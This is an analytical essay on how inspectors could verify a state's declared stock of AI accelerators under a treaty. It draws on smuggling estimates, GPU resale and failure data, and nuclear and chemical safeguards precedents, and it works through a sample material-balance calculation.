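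The first starts with chips that left legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI lists 12 cases from indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts known to have failed. They involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro indictment accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000, so two cases make up almost 90% of the total. The other ten add fewer than 30,000 chips.

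Epoch AI then corrects for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody noticed:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

For Supermicro, it assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers went to China. For Megaspeed, it allows for anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips. It also reduces the whole list by about 20% to account for inaccurate reporting. With the middle value for each, the 282,000 falls to about 150,000.

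The next and weakest step is estimating how much of all smuggling investigators and journalists have detected. Epoch AI's median guess is about 25%, which turns 150,000 into 600,000. Its range is 10% to 80% (a note gives 60% as the upper end), which corresponds to totals from 1.5 million down to about 190,000. The full simulation gives almost the same results, with a median of 530,000 and a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

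No one has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI based its guess partly on the detection rates for tax evasion, about 25%, and corporate fraud, about 33%. It argues that the rate for chips should be higher than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat smuggler also exposes earlier shipments.

Using a single rate for all cases may also be wrong, because a $2.5 billion scheme is probably easier to notice than a suitcase of chips. If Supermicro and Megaspeed were the only cases of their size, and only the smaller ones were multiplied by four, the total would be about 225,000 H100-equivalents, below the bottom of Epoch AI's range. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether other schemes that large remain undiscovered.

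The second calculation starts with the black market in China, where selling the chips is legal. It multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells, a method taken from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, based on reporters who found between 70 and 100, and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. Multiplying the low figures together gives about 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high figures gives 1.8 million. Epoch AI narrows this range considerably by letting sales vary from seller to seller, then adds chips that users import without a broker. The resulting estimate for the two years is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

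Epoch AI averages the two calculations, giving more weight to the first, and gets a lower limit of 290,000, which is higher than that of either calculation alone. Averaging raises the lower limit in this way when the two calculations' errors are unlikely to coincide. These errors might coincide, because three of the larger cases appear in both lists and much of the evidence comes from the same few press investigations. A cautious inspector would therefore use a lower limit closer to 200,000.

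CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 169,000. Since Epoch AI took half of its method from CNAS, the agreement is at most weak evidence that the estimates are right.

### From traced shipments to the estimate

C4ADS used documents instead of a model to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, enough for roughly 540 H100s at $25,000 each. In Chinese government records covering July 2025 to January 2026, C4ADS also found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million.

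| Evidence | Chips |
|---|---|
| C4ADS's purchases by universities and institutes | 56 |
| C4ADS's 50 shipments, at $25,000 per chip | about 540 |
| One case in Epoch AI's list that rests on a plea deal | 1,776 |
| Epoch AI's list without Supermicro and Megaspeed | fewer than 30,000 |
| Epoch AI's whole list | about 157,000 |
| Epoch AI's median estimate | 466,000 |
| Epoch AI's 90% range | 211,000 to 1,086,000 |

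The median estimate is more than 800 times the number of chips in C4ADS's shipments. The two figures are compatible, since a competent smuggler would keep the chips out of the documents C4ADS searched. But an inspector could ask a government to explain each of C4ADS's shipments, whereas with the estimate the inspector could only say that several hundred thousand chips are probably somewhere in the country.

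### Correcting a vendor's country totals

Diversion to China makes vendors' records show too few chips there and too many elsewhere, but it does not change the number of chips in the world.

The correction for chips diverted to China is very large compared with legal sales. Chinese companies held about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Subtracting Huawei's and Cambricon's sales leaves roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents of legally held foreign chips.

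| Smuggled H100-equivalents | Foreign chips in Chinese hands | Compared with legal holdings |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | about 590,000 | twice as many |
| 660,000 | about 960,000 | three times as many |
| 1.6 million | about 1.9 million | six times as many |

These amounts belong on top of sales records only, since customs-based figures for China may already include some of the smuggled chips.

The chips to subtract from other countries' holdings amount to about 3% of the world total, but a few countries probably account for most of them. If all 50,000 of the unexplained Megaspeed chips left Southeast Asia, the import records overstate what the company still has there by 58%, whereas the records are right if the chips are all in warehouses. Epoch AI doesn't break down its estimate by country of departure, and the gap between Malaysian and Chinese customs records is too ambiguous to provide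 that breakdown, so an inspector has no reliable number to subtract from Malaysia's total.

For most countries, the correction for diversion is close to zero. A German company can order accelerators openly and has no reason to pay a smuggler's markup. Buyers turn to middlemen where governments restrict sales, and governments restrict sales to the countries whose AI programs worry them most. They would also most want to check those countries' declarations. Under a treaty, a state that planned to hide chips would likewise use middlemen to avoid buying them under its own name.

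An honest Chinese declaration should therefore include several hundred thousand Nvidia chips that Nvidia's records place in other countries, and the serial number of each would explain a chip missing elsewhere. The owners might be reluctant to declare these chips, since American investigators can use a serial number to trace the supplier, so a treaty might have to promise that declaring a chip would not lead to penalties. Inspectors should be more suspicious if China's declaration matches Nvidia's sales records exactly.

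## Resale, failure and retirement after the first sale

Sales records go out of date even when nobody breaks the law. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) reports that Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ran on 18,688 Nvidia GPUs. But its logs for 2012 to 2019 cover more than 30,000, according to *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023). An inspector who added up every GPU that went into the machine would have overestimated how many it held at any one time by about 60%. Titan is an extreme case, because its GPUs went through three rounds of rework.

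If a treaty counts chips by installed location, only some of these changes affect the count. When one Dutch company sells a server to another, the Dutch total stays the same. If the buyer is Polish, the chips move from the Dutch total to the Polish one. A chip stored in a warehouse still counts toward the world total until it is shredded.

| What happened to the chip | Who could report it | Likely record | Main gap |
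|---|---|---|---|
| The owner sold it | Seller, broker or buyer | Invoice and delivery note | The chipmaker may never hear of the sale |
| A lease ended | Leasing company | Lease schedule and return note | The next user may be in another country |
| A lender took it over | Lender | List of collateral | The chip may not move at all |
| It failed under warranty | Vendor's returns desk | Return and replacement | Covers only chips that someone sends back |
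| It failed later | Owner | Fault log and inventory | The owner may answer to the declaring state |
| The owner scrapped it | Recycler | Certificate or weight ticket | May list servers or tonnes instead of chips |
| The owner stored it | Owner or warehouse | Inventory | Produces no power use or network traffic |

### Who sells used chips, and for how much

Compute Exchange, which runs a marketplace for reserved GPU capacity, opened another for used and refurbished hardware in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). The article reports that buyers have asked for hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs, mainly H100s and A100s. Used A100s are available from specialist resellers, marketplace sites and firms that dispose of companies' old computers, according to Hashrate Index.

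Some second-hand chips are nearly new. Blackwell chips reached the resale market in early 2026, mostly from cancelled orders and reassigned leases, according to Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026). A server maker's order list could therefore include a customer who never took delivery.

Price reports disagree widely. Barkr values GPUs for lenders, so it has an interest in people believing that they hold their value. *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), by the dealer Standard Mobile Company, describes a large supply of cheap hardware. *The market behind AI hardware*, the website of the GPU exchange Stoa, labels some of its prices as illustrative. Laurent (2026) warns in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* that most published figures are asking prices, not completed sales.

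| Source | Used A100 | Used H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Barkr | $10,000–15,000 | $25,000–30,000 |
| Stoa, condition not given | $9,490 (80 GB) | $25,860 |
| Laurent | about $7,800 (40 GB, refurbished) | |
| Standard Mobile Company | $2,800–4,500 | |

Memory size and condition explain part of the spread in resale prices, but the spread still makes the size of the market very hard to estimate. Standard Mobile Company values the GPUs displaced by upgrades in 2025 and 2026 at $4.2 billion. That would be 1.5 million chips if they were all A100s at $2,800 each, or 168,000 if they were all H100s at $25,000.

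Standard Mobile Company also writes that the largest technology companies are clearing out clusters barely two years old. Other evidence suggests that chips stay useful for longer. *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* (Goedecke) reports that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin* (MPAK, 2026) reported in September that B200s were selling for more than at their launch a year earlier. Old chips are especially valuable in China, where five-year-old A100 servers tripled in price to as much as $82,000, or about $10,000 for each of a server's eight chips, according to *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026).

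Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs Princeton's technology policy clinic, doubted in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* that buyers could absorb so many old chips. His main evidence was that H100 rental rates had fallen from over $8 an hour to about $2.10 by December 2025. A data center with limited power might also earn more by replacing old chips with more efficient new ones. The power argument still holds, but the price evidence has weakened, since SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 rental prices surged in 2026.

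### Lenders and leasing companies

Many owners can't freely sell their chips because they borrowed money to buy them. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the loan agreements of three cloud companies, CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, forbid ordinary sales of GPU servers, and that owners rarely move a rack once they have installed it. Lenders could therefore help check claims about what happened to the chips. If a state claimed that a company had scrapped 5,000 mortgaged GPUs, the lender should either have agreed to it or be trying to find out what happened to its collateral.

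Lenders can also become operators. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes a $5 billion loan to xAI. If xAI defaults, the lenders may take over its cluster of 200,000 GPUs near Memphis and rent it out until they recover their money. The chips would then be under new control at the same site.

Leased chips have separate owners and users from the start. Lambda, another cloud company, raised about $1 billion of debt for Nvidia chips that Microsoft will lease (Stanciuc 2026, *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal*). When such a lease ends, the chips may move to a new user and location without a sale. To track them, an inspector would need the leasing company's equipment schedule, preferably with serial numbers.

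### What the chipmaker learns about a resale

Serial numbers could make a resale easy to trace, but only if the seller records them and passes them on. SiliconANGLE's account of Compute Exchange mentions help with sourcing, logistics and the transaction, but no register of serial numbers. Stoa promises a trade with "every step on record", which would help an inspector if the record identifies each chip. An invoice for "64 H100s, used" would show a quantity and a buyer, but not which entries in Nvidia's sales records to update.

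Export law gives the chipmaker little reason to collect information about resales, because its liability for resold chips depends on what it knew, as Avellar and Grunewald note. Suppose Nvidia sells 800 GPUs to a bank, which sells them three years later to a broker, who exports them without a required license. Nvidia no longer owned the chips and could not have stopped the sale, so holding it responsible for every later owner would be harsh. But the rule means that Nvidia may have no record of ordinary resales, which raise no suspicion.

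A chipmaker might worry that a resale register would make it liable by informing it of resales. A treaty could require owners to report resales, and could state that receiving a report does not by itself make the vendor liable. Both seller and buyer should ideally have to report, since a mismatch between their reports would reveal a transfer that one of them had not reported.

### How long chips last

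Epoch AI's Nvidia sales data begin in 2022, partly because Epoch assumes that a typical AI chip lasts three to six years. The data therefore leave out A100s sold in 2020 and 2021, many of which may still be running if Amazon's statement is right.

Companies' accounts are a poor guide to when chips are retired, because changing a depreciation period doesn't take any servers out of use. Depreciation spreads the cost of a purchase over its expected useful life, so a $30,000 chip costs $5,000 a year over six years or $10,000 a year over three. Amazon, Microsoft and Google adopted six years for GPUs and servers and Meta five and a half, according to Barkr. Amazon later cut the period to five years for some servers, which reduced its profit by $677 million in the first nine months of 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) reports that Amazon had lengthened the period from three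 years to four in 2020.

The investor Michael Burry estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Fortune (2025). The research firm Alpine Macro replied that such fears were overstated. They disagree about how quickly chips lose value, but a treaty would have to count even a chip with no value in the accounts, because it can still train an AI system.

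Physical lives can be much longer. Microsoft retired its cloud's V100s, which are two generations older than the H100, in September 2025 after about seven and a half years, according to Barkr. Goedecke traced the popular claim that busy GPUs last "three years at most" to a social media post in which an anonymous investor quoted an anonymous Google employee. Google has said that some of its TPUs were still in full use after eight years. Titan's owners shut it down in its seventh year to make room for a successor (OLCF, 2019), although most of its GPUs still worked.

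Measured failure rates differ by a factor of twenty, partly because researchers count different things:

| Cluster | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Titan, 2012–2019 | Two major types of failure among 19,319 older GPUs | 4,220 GPUs, or 22% in total |
| National Center for Supercomputing Applications, A100s and H100s | GPUs replaced | about 0.45% a year |
| Meta's H100 cluster, 2024 | Faults that interrupted a training run | about 9% a year |

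If all the older Titan GPUs had served for seven years, a 22% failure rate over that period would be about 3.5% a year. Many served for less time, so the true annual rate was higher. The failures were also uneven. Min and colleagues found that they peaked at around three and a half years. Goedecke reports that more than 95% of GPUs in the best-cooled part of the cabinets survived three years.

McNulty traces the 9% figure to Meta's report on its Llama 3 model. Meta recorded 220 interruptions from faulty GPUs or their memory in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 H100s, a rate of about 9% a year. But an interruption doesn't mean the chip is dead. At a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs, software caused 46% of the recorded faults and the building or its surroundings another 13%, according to *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026). An inspector should therefore ask how many chips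 the owner removed rather than how many faults it logged.

Owners also buy spares. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), which covers two and a half years of errors on the Delta supercomputer, projects that large systems would need 5% to 20% extra capacity to cope with GPU failures. Idle spares are working chips, so they belong in a declaration.

### From past sales to expected stock

An inspector who knows each year's sales and a yearly loss rate can estimate how many chips should remain:

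expected stock = sum of each year's sales × (1 − annual loss)^(years since sale)

Suppose vendors sell 100,000 chips to a country in the first year, 200,000 in the second and 400,000 in the third. Suppose also that losses begin the year after the sale and no second-hand chips cross the border. At an annual loss rate of 5%, the stock at the end of the third year is 400,000 + 190,000 + 90,250 = 680,250 chips. At 15%, it is 400,000 + 170,000 + 72,250 = 642,250.

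| End of year | Sold so far | Stock with 5% annual loss | Stock with 15% annual loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 300,000 | 295,000 | 285,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 700,000 | 680,250 | 642,250 | 38,000 |
| 6, with no further sales | 700,000 | about 583,000 | about 394,000 | about 189,000 |

While sales are doubling every year, most chips are too new to have failed, so tripling the loss rate lowers the stock by less than 6%. Once sales stop, the uncertainty from the loss rate grows to almost 190,000 chips. Under a treaty that froze chip sales, old sales records would therefore become less informative every year.

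The 38,000-chip difference in the third year is already a serious problem, since that many chips would fill seven hidden clusters of 5,000. More sales data would not help, because the difference comes entirely from the loss rate. If chips failed independently, chance would rarely change the stock by more than a few hundred. But a bad batch or poor cooling can make one site's losses far higher than another's, so the inspector needs the country's own removal records, chip by chip if possible.

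A constant loss rate also describes retirement poorly, because owners tend to replace a whole cluster at once. At the end of year six, all 700,000 chips in the example would remain if each lasted exactly six years, but none would if each lasted exactly three.

### Scrapping on paper

A state that wants to hide 5,000 chips has to explain why they appear in sales records but not in its declaration. If it claims to have sold them abroad, inspectors can ask the supposed buyer, but if it claims to have scrapped them, there is no later owner to ask or building to visit. Honest owners might also report losing 5,000 chips from a stock of 100,000.

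Second-hand prices can help test a claim that chips were scrapped. At $25,000 each, scrapping 5,000 working H100s would throw away about $125 million, which few honest owners would do. A company short of electricity might unplug them, but it would then sell or store them. The state would more plausibly say that the chips had failed, and inspectors could ask for fault logs and records of repair attempts and replacement purchases. Owners can keep such records. *The Use of Variational Inference for Lifetime Data with Spatial Correlations* (2025) describes data from the Titan supercomputer that give each GPU's serial number, location and life span, taken from inventory checks and failure logs.

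Ordinary disposal paperwork may not prove that anyone destroyed a chip. Maxicom, a Singapore dealer that buys used H100 and A100 servers, offers to destroy any data storage in the equipment before reselling it, but the accelerators are the valuable part that it resells. An inspector who saw "destruction" on a disposal certificate would have to check whether the word refers to the drives or the GPUs.

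Proof would be stronger if inspectors saw retired chips before they were destroyed. Until then, the state could keep the chips on its declaration in a separate category. Inspectors would compare serial numbers with the vendor's records and check the cryptographic identity of any chip that still runs. That check doesn't work on a dead chip, so someone could put the label of a hidden H100 on a broken one bought elsewhere. To make this harder, inspectors could send a random sample to the vendor, which may be able to match the board and its parts with factory records.

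An independent recycler would then crush the processor and its memory while inspectors watched. Removing a connector or cutting the board would not be enough, because a repair shop might move the processor to another board. Crushing the chip would also prevent the state from presenting it again under a different label. The recycler would record every serial number, and the inspectors would keep a copy. The vendor could also mark the chip's key as retired, so that Nvidia's servers could detect a supposedly destroyed GPU if it ever requested attestation, though a hidden data center would presumably keep it offline.

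Inspectors would have only records of chips that owners scrapped before the treaty. A recycler's payment records and weight tickets could support a claim, especially if they predate the negotiations. The treaty could accept a limited number of undocumented losses, based on the age of the chips, and treat the rest as unaccounted for. States would be tempted to use all of a generous limit, but a strict one would leave some honest states having to explain chips that were destroyed years before anyone asked for serial numbers.

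## Matching supplier records with a declaration: methods from nuclear and chemical treaties

After inspectors correct the sales records for resale, failure and scrapping, they know roughly how many chips a state should hold. They then compare that number with the declaration and decide whether any difference is large enough to pursue. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have made similar comparisons for decades. In Iraq in the 1990s, UN inspectors used sellers' records to show that a declaration was incomplete.

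### Matching nuclear shipments with receipts

The IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)* contains the standard terms for nuclear safeguards agreements. A state keeps a separate account for each "material balance area", usually a nuclear plant or part of one. When nuclear material enters or leaves an area, the state must report the change within 30 days of the end of that month. The report identifies each batch and gives the date, the sender and the recipient.

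When Canada ships nuclear material to Japan, both countries report the shipment to the IAEA. The IAEA compares the two reports, a process it calls transit matching. Twice a year, it sends states the results and asks for any information it still needs, according to its safeguards glossary.

The nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept the standard terms, so the IAEA might receive only one report of a shipment to or from them. In July 1974 the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States volunteered to report their nuclear imports and exports, according to the IAEA's *Notification to the Agency of Exports and Imports of Nuclear Material*. Voluntary reporting still leaves gaps, because a receiver may choose not to report a shipment that the sender reports.

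*Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016) puts the number of transactions at about 900,000 a year, of which about 500,000 are transfers. The IAEA's software matches about 95% of transfers within a country but only 25% of those between countries, and staff have to match the rest by hand. If a tenth of all transfers crossed a border, staff would have to match about 60,000 a year, of which 37,500 would be between countries and 22,500 domestic.

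Many matching failures have ordinary causes. *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype* (Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues, 2019) describes cases where the receiver splits a shipment into several batches or combines small shipments into one, so the two reports describe the same material differently. Gilligan and colleagues used two other examples in a workshop exercise. In one, the sender gave the code of a plant that had already closed. In the other, a ship broke down and returned to port after the sender had reported the export.

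Serial numbers would make chip records easier to match. If a sender reports one shipment of 4,000 GPUs and the receiver records three deliveries to three warehouses, software can still match every GPU. In *Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names*, nuclear researchers Whitaker, Gilligan and Oakberg (2015) examined a similar method, which links the numbers on containers to the names of the batches inside.

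Gilligan and colleagues recommend that a receiver of nuclear material first report the sender's batch name and quantity, and correct them later if necessary. This helps software match the two records, but it would be a mistake for chips, because a receiver that copies the sender's figures has not yet made an independent count. A data center should scan the serial numbers of the chips that arrive instead of copying them from the delivery note.

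Speed also matters, because some nuclear transfers remain unmatched for years or decades and become harder to resolve with time. Chips could change owners several times while two governments corresponded about them. Frazar and colleagues built a prototype that tries to match each report as soon as a state submits it and scores how well the two sides' reports agree. The prototype uses a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter unnoticed, but they note that existing automated systems could also provide instant matching and scores.

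States also need to know who is responsible for goods in transit. Under the IAEA's standard terms, the exporting and importing countries agree on when responsibility for nuclear material passes from one to the other, which can be no later than arrival. A country that the material only passes through is not responsible for it. For larger shipments, the exporting country normally notifies the IAEA at least two weeks before packing begins, and the agency can put seals on the material.

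The same rule would settle who declares a server in transit on the reporting date. But excusing transit countries would be risky for chips, since Malaysian customs has found smuggled servers in an airport free zone. A chip treaty should at least require transit countries to record that the goods arrived and left.

### Reports from exporters, confirmed on request

The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) extends reporting from nuclear material to certain equipment. Article 2.a.ix requires the export reports described earlier, which are close to what a chip treaty would need. The importing state has to confirm the details only if the IAEA asks.

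The deadlines are long by the standards of the chip market. The exporter has 60 days after the end of the quarter to report a shipment, and the importer has 60 days to answer a request for confirmation. If equipment leaves on January 2, the IAEA may not hear of it until May 30. Even if it asks for confirmation that day, the answer may not arrive until July 29, almost seven months after the shipment.

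The protocol also lets inspectors visit a location that the importer has confirmed and examine the production and shipping records there. If the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means. However, the IAEA may not check the reported information "mechanistically or systematically". It uses the export reports to decide where to look rather than to account for every item.

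For chips, routine confirmation by importers would be safer than confirmation on request, because a state that intended to hide chips would have to lie about each shipment as it arrived, before it knew which ones inspectors would investigate.

Even well-established reporting systems have many gaps. The IAEA (2020) found that 23 states with an Additional Protocol in force submitted no declarations under it in 2019. Almost all of them had agreements meant for states with little or no nuclear material, so the missing declarations may have mattered little for weapons control. But a chip inspectorate would have to expect missing reports from small states that lack the staff to file them, and some of those states could host large data centers.

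### Chemical trade and annual totals

The Chemical Weapons Convention takes a coarser approach. Within 90 days of the end of each year, every member state declares how much of each listed chemical it imported from and exported to each partner country. The OPCW then compares the importer's figure with the exporter's and records a discrepancy when the difference exceeds the declaration threshold for that chemical, such as 30 tonnes for those on the third list.

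Exporting and importing countries often declare different amounts, which has been a recurring problem for the OPCW. If one country declares that it exported 500 tonnes to another, which declares only 430 tonnes of imports, the 70-tonne difference counts as a discrepancy. Part of the shipment may have arrived the following January, or a small importer may not have known that it had to report. The two countries may have counted a mixture differently or used different customs codes. One may have named the country where the chemical was made, while the other named the port it came from. Many of these problems also affect the mirror statistics for servers.

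Member states have tried to remove the causes. In 2008 they agreed on guidelines that define imports and exports as physical movements between countries and exclude goods in transit. A country reports where the chemical was dispatched from, regardless of where it was made. Since 2017 the international customs system has had separate codes for many of the most traded listed chemicals, so customs officers can identify them more easily. The customs code for accelerators suggested earlier would serve the same purpose.

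But even with better definitions, national authorities cannot tell from an annual total which shipment is missing. They have to go back to individual companies and compare invoices, often more than a year after the goods moved. Errors can also cancel out in an annual total. If a country fails to report 1,000 imported H100s and counts another 1,000 twice, its total will match the exporter's. Chip declarations should therefore list individual shipments with serial numbers, from which inspectors can calculate the annual totals.

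### Growth media in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its weapons programs and sent a special commission, UNSCOM, to check. Iraq denied having biological weapons and admitted only to a small defensive research program.

In late 1994 and early 1995, UNSCOM obtained information on what foreign companies had sold to Iraq. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth media, the nutrients used to grow bacteria, mostly in 1988. Iraq said the media were for hospital laboratories, but its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the imports would have lasted almost 200 years. The media also came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, whereas hospitals normally buy small packages because growth media spoil soon after opening.

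UNSCOM could account for about 22 tonnes of growth media, which left 17 tonnes missing. Iraq said it had sent the missing media to regional hospitals, where rioters had destroyed the supplies in 1991. In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council that Iraq had not credibly accounted for the media. On July 1 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for military use, but denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, a senior official who had overseen weapons programs, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents.

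The sales records came from companies that Iraq did not control, and they made its explanation very hard to believe, though they did not alone prove that it had made weapons. Inspectors could use a similar argument for chips if a state imported 100,000 accelerators but its declared data centers had enough power for only 60,000.

The comparison has limits. Iraq had lost a war, and UNSCOM had much stronger powers than treaties usually give inspectors. The missing amount was also 44% of the imports, far too much to be a measurement error.

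A smaller case shows that ordinary inspectors can use sellers' documents too. Baker describes how Syria told the IAEA that some material was for hospital radiation therapy rooms, but according to the shipping documents, the buyer wanted it for filtering acid.

### The material balance

Most gaps will be much less obvious than Iraq's. Nuclear inspectors deal with them by drawing up a material balance, which works like a bank statement:

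missing amount = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The first three terms give the stock expected from the books, and the last is the stock that someone counted or measured. The nuclear term for the result is "material unaccounted for".

Whether a nonzero result is worrying depends on the type of material. The IAEA glossary distinguishes items, such as sealed fuel rods, from bulk material, such as powder or liquid. For items the result should be zero, and anything else indicates a problem, perhaps an accounting mistake. For bulk material the IAEA expects some difference, because nobody can measure tonnes of powder exactly and some of it sticks to the pipes.

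The agency has standard values for how large that error should be: 0.2% of the material for a uranium enrichment plant, 1% for a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel, 4% for stored scrap and 25% for stored waste. Even a small percentage can be a serious problem at a large plant. A 1% error on 8,000 kilograms of plutonium is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the IAEA treats as potentially enough for a bomb.

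A difference larger than the expected error can come from poor measurements or accounting, so it does not prove that anyone took material. In 2019 such problems affected 21 material balance areas, where the differences were too large to be chance. The IAEA found no sign that anyone had diverted declared material from them.

### A balance for an invented state

Suppose vendors have shipped 520,000 accelerators to a state since sales began, and the state has made another 30,000 itself. It has recorded 40,000 re-exports. Inspectors estimate that owners have retired 45,000 chips, using the survival calculation from the previous section. The opening stock is zero, so the expected stock is:

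520,000 + 30,000 − 40,000 − 45,000 = 465,000

The state declares 400,000 chips, which leaves an unaccounted difference of 65,000.

To judge that number, inspectors need the standard error of each term, which is the typical size of its error. Suppose it is 5,000 for domestic production, 10,000 for re-exports and 15,000 for retirements. If the inspectors estimate shipments from revenue with a 15% error, the standard error for shipments is 78,000. The 15% figure is optimistic because it comes from Epoch AI's Blackwell estimate, which covered worldwide sales excluding China, and dividing sales among countries would add more error.

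Independent errors partly cancel, so inspectors add their squares and take the square root:

√(78,000² + 5,000² + 10,000² + 15,000²) ≈ 80,200

The difference of 65,000 is about 0.8 times this error. If the errors are normally distributed, an honest state would show a shortfall at least this large about one time in five.

Now suppose the vendors hand over shipment logs that are accurate to 1%. The error in shipments falls to 5,200, and the combined error becomes:

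√(5,200² + 5,000² + 10,000² + 15,000²) ≈ 19,400

| | Chips | Error using revenue | Error using shipment logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped in by vendors | +520,000 | 78,000 | 5,200 |
| Made in the state | +30,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Re-exported | −40,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Retired | −45,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| **Expected stock** | 465,000 | about 80,200 | about 19,400 |
| **Declared** | 400,000 | | |
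| **Unaccounted difference** | 65,000 | 0.8 standard errors | 3.35 standard errors |

The same 65,000-chip shortfall is now 3.35 standard errors. An honest state would show a shortfall this large by chance only about once in 2,500 balances. The inspectors now have a strong reason to ask questions, even though the state's behavior has not changed.

After this improvement, retirements account for about 60% of the remaining squared error and shipments for 7%. Perfect shipment logs would raise the result from 3.35 to about 3.5 standard errors, while halving the error in retirements would raise it to 4.5. Inspectors who already have good sales records should therefore focus on finding out what happened to old chips.

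The treaty also needs a rule for when to investigate a shortfall. If inspectors investigate every shortfall of more than two standard errors, chance alone will trigger investigations of about 2.3% of honest states, or roughly one state per round if there are 50. With the shipment logs, two standard errors in this example is about 39,000 chips, enough for seven hidden clusters of 5,000. The balance can reveal a large omission, but inspectors would need to compare serial numbers to find a single cluster.

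Later balances should be easier because once inspectors have checked the state's stock, they can use that count as the opening stock for the next period. They then need to estimate only new arrivals and departures, rather than every retirement since the first sale. They should also add up the results over time, as nuclear inspectors do. If 5,000 chips go missing in each of six periods, and the error in each period's flows is also 5,000, no single period would stand out, but the total of 30,000 missing chips would be about 2.4 times the combined error of 12,200.

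### Errors that all point the same way

The formula for the combined error assumes that each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. Undetected diversion breaks this assumption because it biases a country's total in one direction, and the formula does not account for that bias.

Suppose smugglers took 50,000 of the 520,000 chips out of the invented state without leaving any record. The expected stock would then be 415,000, and the real difference would be 15,000, or about 0.8 standard errors. The inspectors would have calculated a difference of 3.35 standard errors and suspected the state of hiding chips that had already left.

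The error is more dangerous for a state that receives smuggled chips. If smugglers brought in 50,000 chips that no vendor recorded as going there, the state could declare 465,000 chips, match the inspectors' estimate exactly, and still have 50,000 undeclared.

Inspectors can test how much this matters by repeating the balance with different assumptions. If they assume that between zero and 50,000 chips left the country without being recorded, the invented state's difference is between 15,000 and 65,000. This range is much less precise than "3.35 standard errors", but it includes the uncertainty about unrecorded chips.

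Errors can also be linked. If one understaffed agency records both exports and retirements, it may undercount both. In the extreme case, those two errors always move together, so they add directly to give 25,000, and the result falls from 3.35 to 2.5 standard errors.

### Following up a gap

A large unaccounted difference should start a series of increasingly intrusive steps.

| Step | What inspectors do | Precedent or proposal |
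|---|---|---|
| Query | Send the state a list of the missing serial numbers and ask for an explanation | The IAEA can ask a state to clarify any report |
| Exchange of records | Ask other countries, vendors and recyclers to confirm the explanation | Importers of nuclear equipment confirm exporters' reports on request |
| Sampling | Check a random selection of the chips or documents | The draft superintelligence agreement suggests spot checks of sales data |
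| Visit | Go to the address where chips should be, or where they may be hidden | The IAEA can visit certain sites to resolve an inconsistency |

Suppose the invented state replies that 18,000 of the 65,000 chips are in a warehouse whose owner forgot to report them, that it exported another 12,000 without recording them, and that owners scrapped 19,000 more than the inspectors had estimated. It cannot explain the other 16,000.

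The inspectors then ask the countries that supposedly bought the 12,000 chips, and those countries confirm the serial numbers of 11,000. Recyclers' records support 14,000 of the 19,000 scrapped chips. At the warehouse, the inspectors pick 59 serial numbers at random from the state's list of 18,000 and find them all, so they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% are missing. That leaves:

16,000 unexplained + 1,000 unconfirmed exports + 5,000 undocumented losses = 22,000 chips

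The server makers' delivery records show that 9,000 of these accelerators went to one building that is not on the declaration. The inspectors should visit that building first.

The Additional Protocol has rules for this stage that protect honest states from accusations based on a clerical error. The IAEA must normally give the state a chance to explain an inconsistency before requesting access, and may not draw conclusions until the state has had that chance. It must give at least 24 hours' written notice of most visits and state its reasons. It must then report its activities to the state within 60 days of carrying them out, and the results within 30 days of establishing them.

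Twenty-four hours' notice may be too long for chips. A cluster of 5,000 chips fits in 625 eight-GPU servers, which weigh about 81 tonnes. A large crew with a few trucks might be able to remove them in a day. The empty racks and heavy power cables would still look suspicious, but inspectors could not read the serial numbers of the missing chips. A chip treaty would need two exceptions that the IAEA already has. The IAEA can ask for access at two hours' notice when its inspectors are already at a site, and it can skip the request for an explanation if the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

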